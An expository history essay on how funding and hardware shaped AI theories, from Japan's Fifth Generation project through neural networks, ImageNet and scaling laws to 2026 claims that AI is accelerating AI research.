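### Whether resources chose the theory

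Logic programming existed before MITI funded it. Kowalski presented logic as a programming language in 1974, and he and Colmerauer worked without a national project or special computers. Gallaire, who led a research centre in Munich with British, French and German industrial sponsors, also consistently committed to logic. His centre is a less independent example, since Clark thought that it too owed its existence to the Japanese project.

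Gigerenzer's claim that everyday tools suggest theories does not fit the original choice of Prolog either. Furukawa wrote that nobody had done systematic research based on Prolog before the project, so few of the people who chose it can have used it every day. The claim may fit the young engineers better, because they came from industry and then spent years working in logic languages. But there is no record of what most of them came to believe about intelligence.

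The project's resources therefore followed from its theory of intelligence more than the reverse. MITI wanted something original and had the money to build it, and Fuchi and his colleagues persuaded the ministry to build an inference machine. Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" describes ideas that succeed because they suit existing machines, but here the researchers had machines built to suit their idea. The idea then changed when ICOT moved from Prolog to KL1 to meet the demands of parallel hardware.

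MITI seems to have been less committed to logic than the researchers were, since its next programme, Real World Computing, included substantial work on neural networks, which had revived during the same decade. According to Shapiro, the speakers at the 1992 workshop still wanted ICOT to continue, though most thought its hardware would matter less in the long term than its software, and some called the large investment in hardware a mistake. The project had given them ten years of evidence that logic programming worked, but little evidence of how it compared with other approaches, because ICOT had spent its money only on logic programming.

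## The return of neural networks, 1982 to 2012

While MITI was paying for inference machines in Tokyo, neural networks were regaining favour on much smaller budgets. Interest fell again in the 1990s. Most AI researchers accepted the approach only after 2012, when a network trained on two graphics cards won a contest to recognise objects in photographs. According to *Deep Nets* (2018), researchers had developed almost all the basic ideas by the 1990s, but did not appreciate the strengths of these ideas until they had large data sets and powerful computers. Hooker considers this delay perhaps the clearest example of a lost hardware lottery. But training methods and data also improved over the same years, so hardware may not explain the whole delay.

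### How backpropagation works

The perceptron researchers could not work out how to change the weights in the earlier layers after a wrong answer. Backpropagation does this by passing the error backwards through the connections.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. As in a perceptron, each unit adds up its weighted inputs. A hidden unit then replaces any negative total with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, extra layers would not let the network compute anything that a single layer couldn't. In this example every total is positive, so the rule has no effect.

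1. Run the network forwards. The inputs are 1 and 2. The first hidden unit has weights 0.5 and 0.25, so it gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. The second has weights 1 and 0.5, so it gives 2. The output unit has weights 1 and 0.5, so the network's answer is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.
2. Find the error. The right answer is 1, so the output is too high by 1.
3. Work out how strongly each output weight affects the error. Multiply the error by the hidden value that the weight acted on, which gives 1 and 2.
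4. Pass the error back. Multiply it by the weight that links each hidden unit to the output, which gives 1 for the first hidden unit and 0.5 for the second.
5. Do the same for the hidden weights. Multiply each hidden unit's share of the error by the inputs, which gives 1 and 2 for the first unit and 0.5 and 1 for the second.
6. Lower each weight by a tenth of its result. The output weights become 0.9 and 0.3, the first hidden unit's weights 0.4 and 0.05, and the second's 0.95 and 0.4.

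With the same inputs, the network now gives 0.975, which is close to 1. In a deeper network, step 4 repeats from layer to layer.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication. The four hidden weights form a two-by-two table, which step 1 multiplies by the column of inputs. For 100 images at once, the inputs form a table with 100 columns. Steps 3, 4 and 5 are also products of tables. In a network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small image, and 800 hidden units, the first layer needs 784 × 800 = 627,200 multiplications per image but applies the hidden units' rule about negative totals only 800 times. None of the multiplications depends on the result of another, so thousands of simple processors could do them at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor did them more or less in sequence.

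### The revival of the 1980s

In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), described a network that stores memories as stable patterns and can recover a whole pattern from a fragment. Clavin's *The Roots of Neural Networks* recounts the lunches at which Hopfield, the physicist Richard Feynman and the chip designer Carver Mead discussed how brains compute. A workshop on Hopfield's model drew 75 people. By 1986 the meeting had grown to about 150 people, and Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, was a co-host, according to Caltech Magazine's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*.

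Some of the new funding arrived before the new method. *Curriculum Vitae* (Hinton, 2024) lists the research grants of Geoffrey Hinton, a British researcher with a doctorate in AI. In 1982 he received $462,011 from the System Development Foundation to study large networks of neuron-like processors. In 1986 the Office of Naval Research, which had once funded Rosenblatt, awarded Hinton and a colleague $394,843 for two years. Another grant, in 1984, helped him buy a Symbolics 3600, a computer designed for LISP. He went on working on networks even though the machine was suited to symbolic AI, so researchers' everyday tools do not always suggest their theories.

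Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation in 1986. They were not the first to have the idea, but Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits them with popularising it. The method removed the main technical objection to networks with several layers, and small demonstrations needed little computing. Backpropagation therefore explains the revival more directly than better machines do, although cheap computers let many more people try it.

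The most useful early application came from Bell Labs. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues described a network whose architecture they had designed for reading digits. It was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image, which greatly reduces the number of weights to learn. This also eases the perceptron's old difficulty with shapes in unfamiliar places, since the network can detect a shape wherever it appears. AT&T used Yann LeCun's work to sell the first machines that could read handwriting on cheques. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* calls this 1995 success "a false dawn".

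### Support vector machines and the second decline

In 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, formerly of Moscow's Institute of Control Sciences, published a rival method, the support vector machine. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. Only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position.

Many classes cannot be separated by a straight boundary, so the method adds combinations of the inputs. For exclusive-or, adding the product of the two inputs is enough, because it does the same job as a hidden unit that fires only when both are active. An image of 256 pixels has about a billion products of up to four pixels, but the machine never has to calculate them, because it can get the same result from a simple measure of similarity between pairs of images.

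In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik tested their method, the support vector machine, on digits from the US Postal Service, using 7,300 for training and 2,000 for testing. It misread between 4.2% and 4.7% of the test digits, except in its simplest form, which did much worse. LeNet1, a five-layer convolutional network from Bell Labs, misread 5.1% and took longer to train. With a set of 60,000 training digits, the support vector machine's error was 1.1%. It had no built-in knowledge of images, and would have done equally well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

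The two sides had similar resources. Cortes, Vapnik and LeCun all worked at Bell Labs, used the same data and contributed to a joint benchmark in 1994. They probably preferred different methods because of their interests, since their similar machines and money do not explain the difference. Vapnik's earlier work was on guarantees for learning from few examples, while LeCun took inspiration from the brain.

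Data and hardware do help explain why others followed Vapnik. In its plain form, his method compares every training example with every other. That means about 53 million comparisons for 7,300 digits but 1.4 trillion for 1.2 million photographs, so the method was best suited to the small data sets researchers had. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) dates the lull in neural network research to roughly 1995–2005. The textbook notes that the rival methods did not take weeks to train and had strong theoretical guarantees.

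Deep networks also had a fault that faster machines could only partly offset. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter identified vanishing gradients, in which the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. Hidden units at the time commonly had an S-shaped response, and one widely used type passed back at most a quarter of the signal through a connection with a weight of 1. After eight such layers, at most 1/65,536 of the signal remains, so the early layers hardly learn. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) describes much of the next two decades' research as a response to this problem.

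The preference for support vector machines was reasonable in 1995, when they matched or beat neural networks with less effort. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, the conference that had grown out of the Caltech workshop, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers on support vector machines were more likely to be. The preference became harder to defend in 2003, when a convolutional network set a new record on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.40%.

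In the 1990s, what researchers worked on changed more clearly than what they believed about the mind. Support vector machines were not a theory of intelligence, and few people thought the brain worked like one, so a researcher could use them every day and still believe that thought comes from networks of neurons.

### Who continued, and who paid

Few researchers persisted, but the best known had institutional support. In the early 1990s LeCun and Yoshua Bengio both worked at Bell Labs. LeCun later moved to New York University and Bengio to the University of Montreal, as Communications of the ACM reports. Hinton told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that he had moved to Toronto in 1987 partly because the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) offered him a fellowship. According to CIFAR, its first programme, in 1983, was on AI and robotics.

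Hinton's basic research grant from Canada's main science funding council was $61,750 a year from 1993 and $82,500 a year from 1996. He also received money from Ontario and federal research centres, and smaller sums from Apple and DuPont. In 1998 the Gatsby Foundation in Britain gave £10 million over ten years for a new institute of computational neuroscience in London, which Hinton directed until 2001. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton praises Canada's funding council for supporting curiosity-driven research.

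In 2004 CIFAR gave $2.5 million for a five-year programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, directed by Hinton, and in 2009 it gave another $2.5 million. The whole programme cost about 1% as much as Japan's Fifth Generation project. Its members included LeCun, Bengio, Andrew Ng of Stanford, and two of Hinton's former doctoral students, Richard Zemel and Brendan Frey. The programme started a summer school in 2005 (CIFAR, 2024). Hinton's list of the programme's workshops includes one in Toronto in May 2011 on using graphics processors for machine learning.

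This funding favoured a minority view by giving people who already believed in networks regular contact with each other and with new students, at a time when conference referees were discouraging others. It doesn't seem to have created the belief, which Hinton held long before 2004. He told Do that "You shouldn't give up on your belief until you understand why you are wrong." This advice is subject to survivorship bias, because Hinton turned out to be right and won a Nobel Prize, while researchers who followed it and were wrong are much less likely to be asked.

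A government agency for technology and innovation supported Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, through a project on filling in forms automatically, and a company called Lifeware also contributed. The group reached similar conclusions about large networks, so researchers did not need Canadian funding to reach them.

### The first graphics processors

Companies developed graphics processors for video games and animation, which require the same simple calculation for huge numbers of points. This also made the processors good at multiplying matrices. At first, programmers who wanted to use one for anything other than graphics had to rewrite their calculation as drawing operations. In 2007 the manufacturer Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards, which largely removed this obstacle.

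Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a graphics card with 240 small processors to train deep belief networks. In 2006, Hinton and two colleagues had introduced a way to train these networks one layer at a time and without labelled examples, which reduced the problem of vanishing gradients. On large networks, the card was up to about 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor with two cores. It cut the training time of a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The comparable networks in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

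The speed depended on careful programming. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the card spent only 0.5% of the time calculating and the rest moving data in and out. They solved this by keeping the network's weights on the card.

A year later the Swiss group asked whether the elaborate training methods of the previous decade were necessary. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained large networks on MNIST with plain backpropagation and no convolution. They slightly distorted the training digits on every pass, so the networks rarely trained on the same image twice. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. Training it took 114.5 hours on a graphics card and would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor, which was about 40 times slower.

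The previous record was 39 errors, and a difference of four errors could easily be chance. More importantly, a simple old method had done at least as well as the complicated ones. Larger networks of that design also did better than the smallest, which had 1.3 million weights and made 49 errors. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that nobody had published such a test before because deep networks had not seemed to work better than shallow ones and because training big ones on ordinary processors was "next to impossible".

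Their experiment supports Hooker's account better than any other evidence from the period, because the group kept an old method and changed mainly the machine and the amount of training. But Hooker overstates the problem when she writes that it was simply not possible to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors. Bell Labs had trained the five-layer LeNet1 by 1990, and ordinary processors limited the size of networks more than the number of layers.

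By early 2011 the Swiss group was training convolutional networks on graphics cards. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on two sets of small images of objects, and again reported 35 errors on MNIST. These results attracted much less attention than the contest a year later, which used far more varied photographs.

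### The ImageNet result of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs. Its creators gathered them from the web and paid online workers to label them. An annual contest used about 1.2 million of the photographs, in 1,000 categories, for training. A system passed on a test image if the correct label was among its five best guesses.

The winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, the winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on the rest of ImageNet. A single network without the extra photographs had an error rate of 18.2%, so averaging and extra data account for about 3 of the 11 percentage points between the two entries. The runner-up also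 averaged several classifiers, but they relied on image features that people had designed, while the winning networks learned features from the pixels.

Each network had 60 million weights and trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which cost about $500 each when new. A card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the units on each. To limit traffic between the cards, they connected the halves only at certain layers. Units in the third layer received input from both halves of the second, while units in the fourth and fifth received input only from their own card. The split network's error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with about half as many units in most of these layers.

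The memory limit also affected what the network learned. In every run, the first-layer units on one card came to respond mostly to shapes regardless of colour, while those on the other responded mostly to colour. This division resulted from how the researchers had fitted the network onto two cards, though a historian who knew only the finished network might have taken it for a discovery about vision.

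The result was strong evidence that networks could learn to see better than systems with hand-designed features. It provided little evidence about planning or reasoning, the main concerns of symbolic AI. The result also depended on design choices as well as hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues used hidden units that replace negative totals with zero, as in the example above. In one test, a network of these units learned six times as fast as one with S-shaped responses. To keep the network from memorising too much of its training data, they also used dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step.

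Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton expected the machines to matter most from then on. They wrote in "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics processors] and bigger datasets to become available". In 2012 this was a reasonable guess from one series of experiments. AI companies later based their research plans on it.

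### What it would have cost to find out in 1995

Researchers in 1995 could have run a small version of the test. Cireşan and colleagues trained networks of up to 12 million weights to an error below 1% on MNIST in less than two hours. On an ordinary processor of 2010, this would have taken about 80 hours. They estimated that processors had been at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST in the late 1990s, so the training would have taken about 1,600 hours, or two months. A processor of 1995 was slower still and might have needed about a year. Researchers could therefore have shown with one workstation that a big, plain network would beat the support vector machine's 1.1% error. But a difference of a few digits in a thousand would not have shown which method would do better on harder tasks.

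A test on the scale of ImageNet took far more computation. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, a computer with graphics processors in 2014 was a million times as powerful as a desktop machine of the early 1990s. At that ratio, a training run of five to six days would have taken one such desktop about 15,000 years.

Researchers with enough money could have bought many processors. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that the computing power available for one euro grew between 100 and 1,000 times per decade. At that rate, it grew by a factor of between 2,500 and 126,000 from 1995 to 2012. Equipment to match two graphics cards together worth $1,000 would therefore have cost between $2.5 million and $126 million in 1995. The higher figure is probably more realistic, because graphics cards were unusually cheap for their computing power. Researchers willing to make only one attempt a year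 could have managed with between $40,000 and $1.9 million of equipment, if they had found a way to divide the work among many processors.

One attempt would not have been enough, because if the network had failed, nobody could have told whether it was too small, its hidden units were unsuitable or the whole approach was wrong. The 2012 network worked partly because fast machines had let researchers try many designs. MITI could have afforded to try many designs in 1995, but Hinton could not have done so on his research grant of about $60,000 a year.

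The photographs would also have been hard to get in 1995, since the web was small and ImageNet's method of hiring workers online did not exist. Labelling them could have been affordable. At ten seconds an image, one person could have checked all 1.2 million photographs once in about 3,300 hours, or less than two years of work. The bigger difficulty was that researchers had little reason to build a data set far too large for their computers.

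By 2002 the same estimate of computing costs falls to between $100,000 and $1 million for a run of five to six days. That year Hinton received a four-year grant of $487,714 for computing equipment and software. By then a leading group could perhaps have afforded the hardware for a crude version of the ImageNet experiment, ten years before it took place. But it would still have lacked the labelled photographs and some of the training methods, so the shortage of computing power explains the delay up to about 2000 much better than it explains the delay after that.

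## AI companies and the belief in scale

The researchers who won the 2012 ImageNet contest expected faster graphics processors and bigger data sets to improve their results. Over the next decade, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind built their plans on the bolder idea that a fairly simple learning system becomes more intelligent with more compute. In 2026 Alphabet, which owns Google, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is almost 500 times what Japan spent on the whole Fifth Generation project, without adjusting for inflation.

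### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known statement of this belief is *The Bitter Lesson*, published in March 2019 by Rich Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta who also helped to run a nearby DeepMind laboratory. Sutton argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, a program that relied on deep search beat Kasparov in 1997, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. In a DARPA-sponsored speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced features that people had designed.

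Sutton wrote that most AI researchers had worked as if the available computation were constant. That is nearly true during a single project, but not over a career. If computers double in speed every two years, they become 2.8 times as fast in three years and about 33,000 times as fast in 30. Adding human knowledge to a program is often the quickest way to get a better result within a project, and Sutton thought researchers also found it satisfying. On his account, limited computation had encouraged the false theory that a machine needs to contain what people know.

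Sutton's examples are persuasive for the fields he chose, but in all of those fields the method that used more computation had already won. He did not discuss Japan's inference machines, which ran about a thousand times as fast as an ordinary workstation and were not noticeably closer to general intelligence. He could reply that their programs did not learn. But then the choice of method matters as much as the amount of compute, and researchers have to find out by experiment which methods keep improving.

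The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He objected that human insight had also contributed to deep learning's success, because people had designed the convolutional structure of vision networks. Sutton himself had mentioned convolution as one of the few ideas still built into modern vision systems, so the two disagreed mainly about how much human design a successful system needs.

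### What the scaling laws measured

Sutton did not say how much improvement a given amount of compute would buy. In January 2020 a group at OpenAI measured this for language models, neural networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of many sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights. They found several scaling laws, measured regularities by which a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. With plenty of text and a sensible choice of model size, the law for compute was:

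L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C is the compute used in training and C₀ is a constant. L is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3. It then gives the right token a probability of about 5% on a typical guess (e⁻³). More compute would have these effects:

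- Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. The loss falls to 2.67 and the typical probability rises to 6.9%.
- A hundred times the compute gives a loss of 2.38 and a probability of 9.2%.
- A thousand times the compute gives a loss of 2.12 and a probability of 12%.

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The scaling law appealed to companies because it was regular, even though the returns were small. A company could train cheap models, fit a line to their losses, and estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying for it.

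Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how much a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that OpenAI's next large model, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. A version with 13 billion weights was right only about half the time. A smooth fall in loss had brought a large gain in this skill, which the formula for loss could not have predicted.

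### The 2022 correction

In their 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues also advised companies on how to divide their compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a company with a fixed budget must choose between a bigger model and more text. For a tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Companies followed this advice for two years. In 2021, for example, Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion weights on only 270 billion tokens.

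At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different conclusion. They described the loss with a formula that has a separate term for each resource:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from experiments. If a company increases only N, the middle term shrinks towards zero but the last term stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a company with ten times the compute should train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text.

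DeepMind tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as it had used for an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.5% on an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%, because DeepMind had used the compute better, not because it had used more.

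The earlier experiments got the balance between model size and data wrong partly because they were too small. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the disagreement to Kaplan's group studying small models and not counting some of their weights. In a small model those weights are a large share of the total, so leaving them out distorts the trend. Companies had used the Kaplan result to plan models a hundred times larger.

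### Which came first, the belief or the money

Some researchers believed in the importance of compute long before they had much of it. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at Stanford, complained that a severe shortage of computing power was distorting AI research. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs used a power law to predict how well a network would do with more data. They did this to save computing time, by dropping weak designs without training them in full. A shortage of compute had led them to an early scaling law, though they did not turn it into a theory of intelligence.

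OpenAI's history also suggests that the belief in scale came before the money. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in late 2015, and Greg Brockman and Sam Altman at first planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, a co-founder, urged them to announce a commitment of $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless". In February 2016 Altman emailed Musk to ask for $20 million a year for three years (exhibit in their 2026 trial, reproduced in The Tech Emails Files). OpenAI (2024) writes that its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would need "vast quantities of compute", which they estimated would cost billions of dollars a year. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

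OpenAI published that account in response to Musk's lawsuit over its move away from nonprofit status, so it had good reason to stress how much money the mission required. But in December 2018, well before the lawsuit, Musk himself wrote to OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". This makes it much harder to dismiss the 2017 estimate as an excuse made up later.

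In March 2019, the month of Sutton's essay, the nonprofit OpenAI created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return (OpenAI gives the dates in a later account). Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws six months later. OpenAI had therefore raised the money on a belief in scale before publishing the strongest evidence for it.

AI companies presented the theory to investors in a form that made investment essential. Connie Loizos reported in *Sam Altman's leap of faith* (TechCrunch, 2019) that Altman had no plan for making a profit, and had told investors that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. Several of the scaling-law researchers, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Dario Amodei, left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*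 (TechCrunch, 2023) reported that Anthropic had told investors its next model would be ten times as capable as the best existing systems and would cost a billion dollars to develop. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch.

These founders probably meant what they said, because they had held the belief when they had little to gain from it. Money then strengthened the belief within the field. A company that raises billions to buy chips tends to hire people who want to use them, and it produces far more evidence about large models than about anything else. Revenue from customers also pays for more compute, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. He calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a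 rate of eight times a year in early 2026.

Not every researcher with access to large amounts of compute came to believe in scale. Yann LeCun worked for years at Meta, which owned some of the world's largest collections of AI chips, and argued there that larger language models would not reach human-level intelligence. He left in late 2025 to start a company with a different approach.

### How the theory changed when text ran short

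The 2022 Chinchilla correction made text much more valuable. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, GPT-3 would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times what OpenAI had used. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that companies would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if current trends continued. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had helped win the 2012 contest and found OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that the existing way of training on text would end because there is only one internet.

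Companies turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries to solve a problem, receives a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Mikhail Tsetlin's automata of the 1960s learned in a similar way. Reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums and programs that run or fail, but it does not need more human writing. OpenAI used it to train its o1 model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

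This let companies use more compute on each question as well as in training. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that an earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest for American school students. The new model solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Repeated attempts help even more when a computer can recognise a correct answer. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

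The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect the early gains from reinforcement learning to slow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The post reports that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of companies' compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by adding only 9% to its total, but a company that already uses half would need 5.5 times as much compute overall.

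In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported no sign of such a slowdown and added that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. By then the companies had adopted a further version of the theory. They were using compute to run AI systems that write code and carry out experiments, hoping these systems would find better ways to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

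A theory can become impossible to refute if its supporters revise it whenever it meets an obstacle. Sutton's version mostly avoids this problem because in 2019 he named search and learning as the two methods that would keep benefiting from more compute, and the companies turned to both. The 2020 scaling laws did not predict this change because they described only the prediction of text. In 2025, however, Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that language models, the companies' main product, were a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from their own experience.

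### What the bet had delivered by late 2026

The ARC-AGI tests, designed by the French computer scientist François Chollet, help distinguish between the versions of the theory. Each puzzle in the original test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system handles a rule it has never seen, so memorised text is of little use. He reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, despite an enormous increase in training compute. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute per puzzle. Training models to reason had improved scores on this test far more than training bigger models on more text.

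*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the ARC test, on which o3 scored 3%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to a statement from the tests' organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It puts systems in small interactive worlds without instructions, and the best models scored under 1% at first. By November Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. People raised the same model's score by changing how it interacted with the test, which fits Brooks's point about human design better than Sutton's lesson.

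The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% thirteen months later. This increase is strong evidence for the AGI pathway belief that the companies' general approach leads to broadly useful systems. It is weak evidence about which part of the approach mattered, because model size, reinforcement learning, reasoning time and software tools all changed between the two dates.

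The most striking results have been in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A single agent would have needed about a century to work that many hours. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction.

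These proofs support the belief that compute spent on search and reasoning can produce new ideas. How strongly the Navier–Stokes proof supports this belief depends partly on a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 10,000 agents finished an idea that people had already found with AI's help, and the result is weaker evidence that scale can replace human insight.

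The proofs also partly support symbolic AI. A proof checker such as Lean, which OpenAI used for the Unique Games proof, accepts a proof only if every step follows from explicit rules, much as the Logic Theorist's proofs had to follow the rules of *Principia*. Newell and Simon expected machines to find proofs by selective search, and the new systems do search selectively. But these systems learn which steps look promising through training, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the heuristics themselves.

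### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

According to the latest version of the theory, AI progress will accelerate as AI systems take over more of the research. On 5 November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study of this question. Its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

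The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that rival companies might tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that this applied only to well-specified tasks, which are also the tasks on which reinforcement learning works best.

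METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that Anthropic would still have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The study therefore supports the newer belief that AI labour drives progress, and gives little support to the simpler belief that bigger training runs do. However, AI labour also uses a great deal of compute.

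Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers, which is a plausible safety concern and also an obvious commercial one. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. Unreleased models also matter to the public evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the scores of released models alone would fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate.

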